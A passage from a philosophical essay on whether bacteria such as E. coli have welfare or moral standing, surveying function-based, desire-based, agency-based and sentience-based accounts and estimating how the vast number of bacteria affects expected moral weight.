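Bruckner defends the related view that an entity has a welfare if it produces and maintains itself in a way that adapts to its surroundings, and that whatever it pursues or avoids in doing so matters to it. Plants are his main example. Bean plants in windy places grow thicker stems, and a Venus flytrap closes only if something touches its triggers twice within 20 seconds, so it rarely wastes energy on false alarms. A car engine does nothing comparable, but he accepts that some machines of the near future will.

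He argues that self-production best explains why people and deer have a welfare. But people and deer are also sentient, as is every other creature that both sides agree has a welfare, so we can't tell from these cases which of the two properties is responsible.

*E. coli* seems to qualify on Bruckner's view, but Adler's mutants raise a difficulty. They swam toward galactose although they couldn't use it. If pursuing something makes it matter to the cell, galactose mattered to these mutants even though it did nothing to keep them alive. Bruckner could reply that the pursuit was not part of how they maintained themselves. He would then need to identify what maintains a cell, not just what it pursues, before saying what matters to it.

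### When a function harms its owner

McShane argues against Varner and Basl that what helped an organism's ancestors may be bad for the organism itself. She imagines a plant that evolved in a warm, wet climate, where the pores in its leaves kept it cool by releasing a lot of water. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores may kill the plant by doing what they were selected to do.

*E. coli* provides a milder example. In a flask that contains only lactose, its inherited preparation for maltose brings the cell no benefit.

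Basl replies that an organism's ends are nested. We can say the pores are for releasing a lot of water, for releasing an amount that suits the climate, or for helping the plant survive and reproduce. McShane answers that an account of welfare would then have to give priority to survival and reproduction. She adds that even then, a useful new mutation could not be in the plant's interest, because nothing like it has ever been selected.

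That last point is weaker against Basl than against Varner, because Basl's definition only requires that something promote one of the organism's ends. A new mutation can promote survival, which is already one of those ends. But if survival and reproduction mostly determine what is good for an organism, it is unclear why its history should matter to its welfare at all.

Survival and reproduction can also conflict. A plant in a drought might put all its energy into seeds and die, which McShane describes as sacrificing itself for its offspring. If welfare were just leaving more offspring, this would not be a sacrifice. Holm and the philosopher John Nolt therefore leave reproduction out of welfare.

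Dussault uses salmon to make the same point. Natural selection has equipped them to return to the river where they hatched and to spawn there, and they usually die afterwards. A salmon with a defect that kept it at sea might live longer and suffer less. By Basl's definition, the defect frustrates one of the salmon's ends and is to that extent bad for it. Basl's definition covers only organisms that feel nothing, so he could say that a salmon's feelings change the verdict. Dussault would reply that it is odd for working parts to contribute to a bacterium's welfare but not to a salmon's.

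Designed functions lead to stranger results. McShane imagines someone building a car with a button that makes it explode. The button's function is to make the car explode, but it is hard to see how exploding could be good for the car. An engineer might likewise build a bacterium that kills itself once it has cleaned up an oil spill. If a designer's choices create ends as natural selection does, the bacterium's death would promote one of its ends and would to that extent be good for it.

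### Moosavi's beneficiaries

Moosavi thinks these accounts fail for the same reason. They try to derive what is good for something from facts about what caused it to exist or persist. She uses Bedau's example of a stick that floats down a river and lodges against a rock. The stick creates a backwash that holds it in place. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, but staying there doesn't benefit the stick.

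She also points out that having an end is different from benefiting when it is achieved. Eyes are for seeing, but seeing benefits the person rather than the eyes. Basl's definition assumes that whatever has an end also benefits from achieving it, without explaining why this holds for a whole bacterium when it doesn't hold for an eye.

Her own version reverses the order of explanation. Following Bedau and Peter McLaughlin, she holds that saying a part has a function already assumes that someone or something benefits when the part performs it. She then looks for the beneficiary. A car can make noise and carry people, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people, the beneficiaries, want from it. A tree's roots would still have the function of absorbing water if no person or animal had any use for the tree, so the beneficiary must be the tree itself.

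This gives her a better answer than Taylor's to the problem of synthetic organisms, because what matters is who benefits from a function, not who caused it to exist. Breeders gave Merino sheep long wool for people's benefit, but the sheep's heart has a function that doesn't depend on anyone's use for the sheep. Arto's membrane would have such a function too, even though engineers designed it.

Moosavi acknowledges that her argument depends on a theory of functions that many philosophers of biology reject. She also acknowledges that it can't be used to discover which things have interests or what those interests are. It shows only that people who already accept certain claims about functions are committed to thinking that organisms have interests.

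This is a serious limit for bacteria. When a biologist says that the protein CheZ has the function of removing phosphate from CheY, she may mean only that selection favoured CheZ because it does this, or that this is how CheZ contributes to chemotaxis. Neither meaning implies that the cell benefits. A sentientist can accept everything the biologist knows about CheZ and still decline to use "function" in Moosavi's sense.

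A biological function doesn't always benefit the cell that performs it. The proteins that kill an infected bacterium, for example, help neighbouring cells. Moosavi's argument requires only that some functions benefit the organism, so this isn't a counterexample, but it does mean that biologists would have to identify the beneficiary of each function separately.

### From interests to a reason to act

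Even if one of these accounts is right and sugar is good for *E. coli*, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to provide it. Basl mentions a view on which "good for" in such cases means only "helps to achieve a certain end". Petrol is good for starting fires in this sense, but that isn't a reason to start one.

Basl accepts that bacteria have interests but denies that these interests matter in practice. His paper on machines describes biologists who could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them, with no side effects. He thinks this would be permissible, and infers that what people legitimately want takes priority over the interests of things that feel nothing, however many of those interests are at stake.

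The example doesn't establish that much. If the knowledge is worth K and the loss of each tree counts for w, destroying the trees is permissible as long as

1,000,000 × w < K.

So w could be zero or anything less than a millionth of K. The difference would matter for bacteria because there are so many of them. Basl acknowledges that his example won't persuade people who disagree about the value of such research, and thinks any other example would beg the question too.

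Basl's book has a different example, in which the last woman on Earth decides whether to destroy her remaining artefacts. She seems to have no duty to spare them. The example is modelled on an older one, in which the last man on Earth decides whether to wipe out all remaining life, none of it sentient. Moosavi replies that the last woman may have no duty because artefacts have no interests, rather than because their interests don't matter. The comparison also depends on treating the two cases alike. Someone who thinks the last man does wrong and the last woman doesn't has a reason to doubt that organisms and artefacts are on a par.

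Dussault suggests that biocentrists talk about the health of plants and bacteria instead of their welfare. Biologists attribute diseases to plants without supposing that plants feel ill. People can also be better off when they are less healthy. Someone who never wants children, for example, might benefit from a disease whose only effect is to make her infertile. Biocentrists could then concede to Sumner that welfare requires a subject with attitudes, and still hold that an infected bacterium is literally in a bad state.

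This sensibly avoids a long argument about the word "welfare", but it doesn't answer the moral question. Dussault says the answer depends on what makes care and respect for something rational, which he does not try to settle. For a dog, the capacity to feel pain is an obvious candidate, since "because it hurts" is a good answer to someone who asks why he shouldn't kick it. It would not be a good answer to say that the kick would stop the dog from doing something that helped its ancestors reproduce, yet the function argument provides only answers of this kind for a bacterium.

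## Desires, and moral standing without feeling

Another good reason not to kick a dog is that the dog doesn't want to be kicked. This reason doesn't refer to pain, so it might also apply to a being that wants things but feels nothing. If *E. coli* wanted sugar as a dog wants its dinner, someone arguing that the cell's goals should count could appeal to that desire instead of to what helped its ancestors reproduce.

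But having a goal is not the same as having a desire. By Nagel's test the thermostat has a goal, yet few people think it wants the room to be warm. Bennett, in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, calls goal or purpose the "parent concept" of desire, and argues that what an animal thinks affects its behaviour only in combination with what it wants. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that what an animal wants also affects its behaviour only in combination with what it thinks. A dog that trots to an empty bowl may want food and think the bowl holds food, or want water and think it holds water. To find out whether an animal has desires, experimenters need to change what it wants and what it thinks separately.

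### Two tests with rats

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues count an action as goal-directed only if it depends on both how much the animal values the outcome and whether the action produces that outcome. This definition is much stricter than Nagel's. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* treats sensitivity to the outcome's value as the sign of a desire, and sensitivity to the causal link between action and outcome as the sign of a belief.

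To test for desire, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats in 1981 to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Another group got the pellets and the illness at unrelated times. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the rats that became ill after eating the pellets later pressed the lever less. The lever delivered nothing during this final test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are bad. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing even after the pellets have been paired with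 illness.

Researchers test whether an animal believes its action causes an outcome by breaking the link between the two. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual version, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts getting the same food whether it presses or not. Animals that have learned what the lever does then press it less. *Controlling one's world* reports that marmosets working for fruit juice also pass this test, and nobody seems to doubt that dogs would too.

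An animal can pass one test without the other. In the experiment on memory, rats given the drug MK-801 still responded to a change in the food's value, but apparently not to a change in what their actions produced. Passing the value test alone isn't strong evidence of a desire, because an animal that has simply learned to approach a food tray also approaches it less when the food loses its value.

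Balleine and colleagues found a similar split within individual rats. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Some rats got the lithium injection straight after the session and others six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, the rats injected straight away did the second action less, but not the first. They did the first action less only if they had tasted the sucrose again since falling ill. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a simple conditioned process influences the action closest to the reward, while the more distant action depends on a value the animal has learned from experience.

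Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that failed a harsher version of the belief test. A small light had always signalled food, so the pigeon pecked at it. Then the experimenters cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out, the light began to signal food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food by holding back made it start pecking again, so it can't have been pecking because it believed that pecks produced food.

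Heyes and Dickinson do not accept useful behaviour as evidence of a desire, because evolution can make behaviour look sensible wherever the animal normally lives. Pecking at food signals, for example, is normally useful to a pigeon. To find out whether an individual animal is acting on a belief and a desire, researchers have to put it where the behaviour no longer has its usual results. Without such a test, they say, we could credit sunflowers with wanting the light.

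### The same tests on a bacterium

Adler's mutants, which gathered around a sugar they couldn't use, come close to a value test. The comparison with the rats is imperfect because galactose had never been useful to these cells, so it hadn't lost its value. A closer test would be to take normal *E. coli* that had been living on galactose, block the enzymes that digest it while leaving the receptors intact, and see whether the cells still gathered. They probably would, because their receptors detect the sugar directly.

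The cell's metabolism has some influence on where it swims, through the receptor Aer. If a sugar stopped yielding energy, any attraction that came through Aer should fade. But the rats pressed the lever less before any pellet arrived, whereas a cell in a gradient is already taking in the sugar and responding to its present effects. The cell is more like a rat spitting out a bad pellet. Chemotaxis may not permit a clean value test at all, because the cell can't seek a sugar without touching it.

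The belief test is easier to adapt to bacteria, and the 1974 experiment in which attractant rose throughout the water comes close to doing so. The attractant rose whatever the cells did, much as rats in the test get free food whether or not they press a lever. Unlike the rats, however, the cells responded by running for longer.

Someone could also put a bacterium in the pigeon's predicament, using an apparatus that followed one cell, raising the sugar level whenever the cell tumbled and lowering it whenever the cell ran. From what biologists know of the circuit, each rise would make the next run longer, and that run would lower the sugar level again. The cell's memory lasts only about four seconds, so it could never learn to respond differently.

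Heyes and Dickinson warn that an animal may fail such a test because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. For example, rats that had drunk sucrose only when hungry didn't adjust their efforts to get it when thirsty until they had drunk it in that state. This is less of a worry with *E. coli*, because biologists can trace the pathway from the receptors to the motors and have found nothing in it that could store a record of a run's consequences.

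The lineage does better than the cell, since strains that repeatedly encountered lactose without maltose eventually stopped preparing for maltose. But Heyes and Dickinson insist that the individual's rationality is what matters, not evolution's.

### What theories of desire imply for *E. coli*

Dickinson's tests were a way of detecting desires in animals, but philosophers disagree about what a desire is. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen 2024) sets out one influential view, on which a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour likely to bring about the desired thing. This definition does not mention consciousness. Under it, *E. coli* has desires if the methyl groups on its receptors amount to a belief about recent concentrations, and the thermostat has them if its temperature reading is a belief about the room.

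That seems too generous. A dog that knows where the cat is can use that to chase the cat or to avoid it, depending on what the dog wants. The methylation record affects only how soon the cell tumbles. If a belief has to be available for more than one purpose, neither the cell nor the thermostat has beliefs, and so neither has desires of this kind.

Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004 that to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward, so that getting it sets off a learning signal in the brain. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting becomes more likely to sit. An ordinary thermostat learns nothing when the room reaches 20 degrees. *E. coli* also learns nothing from reaching sugar, because once its receptors have adapted, the circuit works as it did before. Gelber's paramecia would be better candidates for having desires if bacteria on the wire really taught them to cling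 to it.

A third kind of theory emphasises the content of desires. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, says that a desire is always for something and that it motivates. The dog plausibly has inner states that represent its dinner and motivate it to act. The thermostat again meets this standard better than *E. coli*, because its dial represents a target temperature, while the bacterium's chemotaxis circuit contains no known representation of a destination. On teleosemantic theories, the cell may have such a representation because of its ancestry, but then an accidental duplicate without that ancestry would have no desires.

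Even something that plainly has desires may not matter morally. Godfrey-Smith quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2007 that invertebrates want things and make simple plans, yet make "no direct claims on us". Carruthers treated that last point as something any moral theory has to accept, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree. But his view shows that someone can accept that insects have desires and still ask why those desires should matter.

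### Wanting something without caring about it

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy doing it, has no wish to hear anything, and sees no good in it. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, thinks this bare disposition can help explain what the man does but can't make it sensible. A positive feeling about it, or a belief that it would lead to something good, could make it sensible. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, is inclined to say that the man does want the radios on and has at least a weak reason to turn them on.

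If *E. coli* has a desire for sugar, it is at best a desire like this one, so it matters whether satisfying such a desire benefits anyone. Mogensen starts from the desire-fulfilment theory, which says that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford have argued that if desires needn't be conscious, this theory implies that beings without consciousness can be well or badly off. Mogensen thinks the argument proves too much. Corporations pursue aims, and there are good philosophical reasons to say that they literally have desires, but hardly anyone feels sympathy for a corporation such as Samsung.

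Mogensen therefore distinguishes two kinds of desire, following Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood. A behavioural desire is just being motivated to bring something about. An attitudinal desire also involves finding the prospect attractive. When George H. W. Bush agreed to his opponents' budget demands, he said "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". He had a behavioural desire to agree but lacked the attitudinal one. Or suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it. You have done what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but you seem to have given something up. He concludes that only fulfilling attitudinal desires makes a life go better, and that these desires involve a disposition to positive emotion, or to something like it.

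This threshold is much higher. It excludes the corporation and the thermostat, and also *E. coli* unless the cell has something like emotions. Mogensen thinks emotions may occur without consciousness, so the threshold doesn't by itself require consciousness. For example, a driver fighting to control a skidding car may notice only afterwards, from the marks of his nails in the steering wheel, how frightened he was. In experiments by Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They reported no change in how they felt, but the faces affected how much of a lemon-lime drink they poured and drank.

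Critics suspect that the volunteers had feelings too faint or brief to report. The volunteers were also all conscious people, who normally feel their emotions. Even if such people sometimes have an emotion without noticing it, that isn't much evidence that a being with no feelings at all could have one.

To test whether such a being would matter, Mogensen uses Kagan's story about a planet of robots that make art, form friendships and raise families but aren't conscious. A scientist has captured a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs him to stop. Kagan is sure that it would be wrong to go on, because the robots are agents with preferences about their own lives. Mogensen agrees but gives a different reason. Corporations are also agents in Kagan's sense, yet nobody minds breaking one up. The mother's desperation is what moves the reader, so Mogensen infers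 that agency together with emotion is enough for moral standing.

He doesn't put much weight on the story, since it's hard to picture a desperate mother without picturing her feeling desperate. He concludes that we should give at least modest credence to the view that emotion without consciousness is enough for moral standing. He is much more confident that desires without anything like emotion don't contribute to welfare.

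The dog easily meets this standard, and flies may. When experimenters repeatedly passed a shadow like a predator's over fruit flies, the flies moved and hopped more with each pass and took tens of seconds to settle down. The shadow also affected whether starved flies stayed at a patch of food. An anti-anxiety drug made flies more willing to explore open spaces. *E. coli* also takes a few seconds to return to normal after a pulse of attractant, but the pulse changes only how often the bacterium tumbles. The flies' state lasted longer and affected several kinds of behaviour.

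### Welfare goods without a subject

Mogensen assumes that anything that can have the things that make lives go well can have a good or bad life. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini defended the same assumption, which they call Simple Connection, in a 2025 article on the welfare of AI agents. If knowledge and satisfied desires are good for people, and an AI agent can have them without being conscious, then this principle implies that the agent has welfare. Veit rejects the principle in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, and one of his counterexamples is a bacterium.

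Veit argues that health is plausibly one of the things that make a life go well, and biologists can judge one bacterium healthier than another. Simple Connection would then imply that bacteria have welfare. Veit finds this absurd and concludes that health is good only for a being that can feel pleasure or pain. A biocentrist would welcome the result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could avoid it by denying that health is good in itself and counting only desires and knowledge. Whether Simple Connection includes *E. coli* therefore depends on which things someone thinks make a life go well.

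Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue against requiring consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, then give it a single, unchanging experience of a plain white visual field. It's hard to believe that this experience makes the being's satisfied desires start to matter. They think a constant mild pleasure unrelated to what the being was doing wouldn't do so either.

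Veit agrees about the white field. He thinks the being with the constant pleasure would have a welfare, but its desires wouldn't contribute to that welfare because nothing connects them to the pleasure. They would contribute if the being felt satisfaction when it achieved what it wanted. He adds that a desire matters to a person's welfare only if she has experienced it at least once. If scientists told her she had been working all her life toward something that had never consciously attracted her, she wouldn't think that achieving it had made her better off.

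That seems right about people, but it gives consciousness a different role from the one Veit intended. He set out to show that a being must be conscious for any good to benefit it, even a good it never experiences. His best example suggests instead that each desire needs its own link to experience. Both requirements exclude the thermostat, and *E. coli* if it feels nothing, but the dog meets them.

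### Zombies and Vulcans

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being just like a human except that it isn't conscious. Chalmers asks which way to send a runaway trolley if a conscious human is tied to one track and five zombies to the other. He would save the human, as many people would. He is much less sure whether to save one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies. In practice he would save the zombies, because he might be wrong to think that they don't matter.

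Even if zombies matter morally, it doesn't follow that bacteria do, because a zombie can make plans, keep promises and judge that science is worth pursuing, and *E. coli* can't. But a zombie that is physically identical to a human is also alive. It repairs its tissues, fights infections and has a heart whose function is to pump blood. Biocentrism, the view that being alive is enough for moral standing, therefore implies that the zombie has moral standing. Anyone who is sure that zombies don't matter at all has to reject biocentrism, and with it the biocentric argument that bacteria matter. Chalmers says that if a tree can matter a little for its own sake, then presumably a zombie can too.

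Chalmers's other thought experiment concerns Vulcans, named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and have projects, such as advancing science or helping their families, but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human. If he is right, the capacity for good or bad feelings isn't necessary for moral standing.

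He supports this by considering people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd for a Vulcan, whose feelings are only slightly fainter, to hardly matter at all. If they matter less, then so do real people with a narrow emotional range, which he also finds monstrous. But a similar argument can be made against his own line between conscious beings and zombies. Chalmers discusses a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is an occasional sensation of brightness. He is only somewhat inclined to give it any moral standing, and if it has none, consciousness alone can't make the Vulcan matter.

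Chalmers tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being some moral standing, and that conscious thought gives it the full standing of a human. On this view, the dog has at least some standing, while *E. coli* and the thermostat have none unless they are conscious or can matter without consciousness, like the tree in his example. He says a Vulcan's projects should count and a zombie's identical projects shouldn't because things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. A zombie would say that its projects were meaningful to it, however, and Chalmers admits that his views about zombies are unsettled.

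A growing number of philosophers doubt that moral standing requires consciousness. Mogensen lists Kagan, Bradford and Joshua Shepherd among them. François Kammerer goes further. He argued in 2022 that if the mind is purely physical, consciousness probably has no special moral importance, and that ethics should learn to do without it. His argument would remove the usual reason for excluding bacteria without giving a reason to include them. We would still need to know what feature gives a dog moral standing, and whether *E. coli* shares that feature.

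### Agency and autonomy

The philosopher Nicolas Delon thinks that agency is enough for moral standing. *Agential value* argues that some things are good for a being because they promote its aims or because they exercise its agency, as planning, exploring and playing do. A being that feels nothing could then have a welfare, and therefore moral standing. Delon thinks sentience is also enough, so the dog qualifies on both grounds. He denies that merely being alive is enough, and he says that present-day computers have no moral standing. Presumably thermostats have none either.

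Whether *E. coli* counts as an agent depends on how much agency requires. Godfrey-Smith finds agency throughout cellular life, wherever an organism tracks what is going on and responds in pursuit of its own good. His example is the evening primrose, whose flowers made sweeter nectar within three minutes of "hearing" a recording of a bee. He doubts that such a plant can feel, but he resists the idea that this makes the good it pursues different in kind. If Delon's principle covers agency this simple, bacteria have moral standing, and it is hard to find a living thing that lacks it.

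Wilcox also makes agency the test of moral standing, but he sets the bar much higher. An agent must be able to act intentionally, for reasons made up of desires and beliefs or something like them. A lily growing toward the light isn't an agent in this sense, and a bacterium that fails both of Dickinson's tests probably isn't either. Wilcox argues that every agent is sentient, and that his test therefore picks out the same beings as sentientism. His reason is that agents must want some things for their own sake, and on a popular theory of pleasure, satisfying such a desire produces a pleasant feeling.

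The last step looks doubtful. Under the theory of pleasure he relies on, an experience is pleasant because the being having it wants it for its own sake. It doesn't follow that a being with no experiences would start having pleasant ones when it got what it wanted. Kagan's robots would be a counterexample if they are possible.

In his later paper, Mogensen argues for a basis for moral standing that doesn't involve welfare. He describes Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges accurately what is worthwhile, and acts on those judgments, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. She has no emotions, so he thinks nothing can benefit or harm her. Yet he holds that it would be wrong to kill any number of beings like her to give a hamster a berry.

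He points out that we can wrong people without making them worse off. It's wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if the extra protein would do her good, because what she eats is her decision. If duties like this come from respect for a person's capacity to govern her own life, we could owe them to Artemis too. Her standing might still depend on consciousness. Patients with blindsight can guess what is in a part of their visual field where they see nothing, but they don't seem justified in believing their guesses. If perception can justify beliefs only when it is conscious, an agent who relies on perception must be conscious to be rational.

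Autonomy is the most demanding basis for moral standing, and even the dog presumably lacks it. The dog still has standing because it can suffer. *E. coli* has no judgments to respect. The best basis in this paper for giving the cell standing is a theory of welfare that Mogensen rejects, on which a living thing does well by developing and exercising its natural capacities. He notes that even plants and single-celled organisms could do well in this sense without feeling anything.

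Mogensen also thinks that autonomy and welfare call for different treatment. Someone who asks for money to buy food has a claim on our help that he wouldn't have if he wanted to give the money to his church, even if the church matters more to him than eating. Autonomy is therefore mainly a reason not to interfere with a being's projects. Respect for Artemis's autonomy would be a reason to leave her alone, but not to add the success of her projects to a total of everyone's welfare.

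## The chance that cells feel, and the weight of their numbers

If starving felt bad to *E. coli*, the bacterium would have moral standing for the same reason a dog does, and nobody would need to derive its interests from natural selection or self-maintenance. Most neuroscientists think only animals with a nervous system can feel anything. But bacteria are so numerous that even a tiny chance that they feel might matter a great deal.

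### The claim that every cell feels

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška think that all and only living things are conscious. On their view, a bacterium is aware of itself and has good and bad experiences. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) point out that bacteria remember, find their way, anticipate events and, in some colonies, run risks to help other cells. Reber and colleagues find it "simply inconceivable" that unthinking genetic mechanisms produce all this, since each ability would have had to evolve separately.

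Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reply that a few chemical reactions account for chemotaxis, and that supposed cases of bacterial learning are responses that natural selection built in. They also show that appearances can mislead. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims toward GABA, which carries signals between nerve cells in animals. But plant roots also release GABA, and the bacterium uses it to find and infect them.

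A complete physical explanation of chemotaxis doesn't rule out feeling, any more than it rules out goals, so Robinson and colleagues go too far when they say that the equations for it leave "no place for consciousness". A safer conclusion is that chemotaxis is poor evidence about feeling either way, because a cell with the chemotaxis circuit would swim the same way whether or not it felt anything.

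Part of the dispute is about what words mean. Reber and colleagues deliberately treat "sentience", "consciousness" and "cognition" as loose synonyms. Storing and using information then counts as feeling by definition, even though chess programs also store and use information.

Their other evidence is that anaesthetics also work on plants. They ask why an organism that feels no pain would be sensitive to substances that block pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that this sensitivity is expected, because anaesthetics act on ion channels (pores that let charged particles through a membrane) and other structures that plant and animal cells share. Plants do make morphine and cocaine, but they store them away from their living cells and release them when an animal bites through the tissue, so the drugs act on the animal rather than the plant.

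Reber and colleagues also pose what they call the emergentist's dilemma. If feeling first appeared in birds, say, then the first bird that felt anything had ancestors that felt nothing, and emergentists have to explain what changed. *Neurobiological emergentism* replies that single cells can sense things without being sentient, and that feeling emerged later. The change still needs explaining, but Reber and colleagues admit that they have the same problem at the origin of life, when lifeless chemistry produced the first cell. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, look for an answer in structures such as the cell's electrically excitable membrane. Even if they have found the right structure, it is unclear why a change in its voltage would feel like anything.

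### Responding to value and feeling it

The philosopher Evan Thompson is more sympathetic than most critics to the idea that cells feel, but more careful than its defenders. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he accepts Weber and Varela's view that some things are good or bad for a bacterium and that it responds to them, then asks whether it must also feel them as pleasant or unpleasant.

Someone could argue that a bacterium must feel, because it responds to good and bad things with attraction and repulsion, and these are feelings. Thompson thinks that calling these responses feelings assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The immune system and an ant colony also maintain themselves and respond to threats, but people don't usually think of either as a sentient individual. To show that a bacterium's responses involve feeling, biologists would need to find something it does that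 they can't explain without assuming that it feels, and so far they haven't.

He finds the case for restricting feeling to animals inconclusive too. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a test for an open-ended kind of learning, in which an animal can link new combinations of sights, smells or sounds to one another, even across gaps in time. Most vertebrates and some insects and octopuses seem capable of this learning, which depends on a brain. But Ginsburg and Jablonka offer it only as a sign that feeling is present, so bacteria that fail the test might still feel something.

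Thompson thinks all such tests are circular. Scientists need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which organisms feel, but they can test it only on organisms that they already assume do or don't feel. Impressions of bacteria aren't much evidence either. Godfrey-Smith decided against attributing feeling to bacteria because, when one looks at what they do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson, who once watched films of bacteria with the biologist Lynn Margulis, has no difficulty seeing feeling in them, and Margulis believed that they were conscious.

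Thompson's arguments are compatible with a chance of one in ten or one in a trillion that cells feel, so even if both cases are inconclusive, the chance need not be a half. Multiplying the chance by the number of bacteria gives a result 100 billion times larger for the first figure than for the second.

### Where Birch draws the line

Governments sometimes have to act before scientists agree about who can feel. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed rules for such cases in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, examine in detail. Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if two conditions hold:

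- The evidence implies a realistic possibility of feeling that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
- The evidence is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the being and to design precautions.

All adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses and most crabs are candidates for sentience. Spiders, insect larvae and nematode worms need more research first. Bacteria don't qualify, and Birch thinks leaving people free to choose between a dog and its bacteria "would be morally beyond the pale".

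Readers of the book disagree about how Birch treats biopsychism, the view that all life is sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that he dismisses it as speculation, outside the "zone of reasonable disagreement". *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024) and a commentary by Lakhany both say that he puts it inside. Lakhany argues that if it is inside, Birch faces a dilemma. If he lets every reasonable view count, all living things become candidates and the rule gives no guidance. If he insists on the kind of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant, he has taken a side against them.

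Birch could reply that policy needs evidence people can act on, and that nobody knows how to make a bacterium's life feel better. This is a sensible reason not to pass laws about bacteria. But it doesn't lower the chance that they feel, so anyone who makes decisions by multiplying the chance that a kind of organism feels by how many of them there are still has to include bacteria.

### The sum

William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that the Earth has about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea (similar single-celled organisms), most of them deep under the ground or the sea floor. Later drilling in the South Pacific found a thousand to ten thousand times fewer cells than at the same depths elsewhere. In 2019 Hans-Curt Flemming and Stefan Wuertz put the total at about 1.2 × 10³⁰, so 10³⁰ is a reasonable round figure.

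Let p be the probability that bacteria feel, and let w be how much one bacterium would count against one human if they do. The expected weight of all bacteria, measured in humans, is then

10³⁰ × p × w.

There are about 8 × 10⁹ humans, so humans outweigh bacteria only if

p × w < 8 × 10⁻²¹,

which is less than one part in a hundred billion billion.

| Chance that bacteria feel | Humans outweigh them only if one bacterium counts for less than |
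|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of a human |
| 1 in a million | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of a human |
| 1 in a billion | 8 × 10⁻¹² of a human |
| 1 in a million billion | 8 × 10⁻⁶ of a human |

These limits may be less strict than they look, because a bacterium is very small. *E. coli* weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so if moral weight were proportional to body mass, one cell would count for about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of a human. All bacteria together would then count for more than all humans if the chance that bacteria feel were above about one in 1,800. If the chance were one in a million, humans would count for more than 500 times as much as bacteria. Body mass is a crude measure of moral weight, but the example shows that the number of bacteria alone doesn't settle the answer.

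The sum also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If one ordinary bacterium feels nothing, probably none of them do. A one-in-a-million chance that bacteria suffer therefore means that there is almost certainly no suffering among them and a very slight chance of an enormous amount, not that a millionth of them are suffering.

How active cells are might matter as well as how many there are. Cells deep underground may take a thousand years or more to divide, and some use energy extremely slowly. If they have feelings, they may have far fewer in a day than a cell in the human gut does.

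No ordinary choice affects all bacteria. If washing your hands kills a million of them, and p × w is just at the limit, together they count for less than a hundred-trillionth of a person. A decision about a whole ocean or planet would affect far more bacteria, so their combined weight could be much greater.

### Tomasik's wager and the two envelopes

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of wild animals, worked through such a sum with his own estimates. He didn't think he could reasonably put the chance that bacteria are sentient below one in a hundred million. If they are, he thought there was at least a one in a hundred chance that he would value a bacterium within a factor of a hundred or so of a large animal. Multiplying the two probabilities and dividing by that factor of a hundred gives about 10⁻¹². By this estimate, 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria would count as much as 5 × 10¹⁸ humans,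 which exceeds both the human population and his estimate for insects.

The argument is hard to limit to bacteria. Cells inside animals also undergo damage and stress, and a man produces about 100 million sperm a day, each of which swims on its own. If a bacterium counts because it might feel, it isn't obvious why a sperm cell shouldn't count too.

Tomasik came to think that the calculation fails for a reason similar to the one behind the two-envelopes puzzle. In that puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you are holding one of them. The other seems equally likely to contain double or half as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times as much, so you seem to gain by swapping. But the same argument would apply whichever envelope you held, so the reasoning must be wrong.

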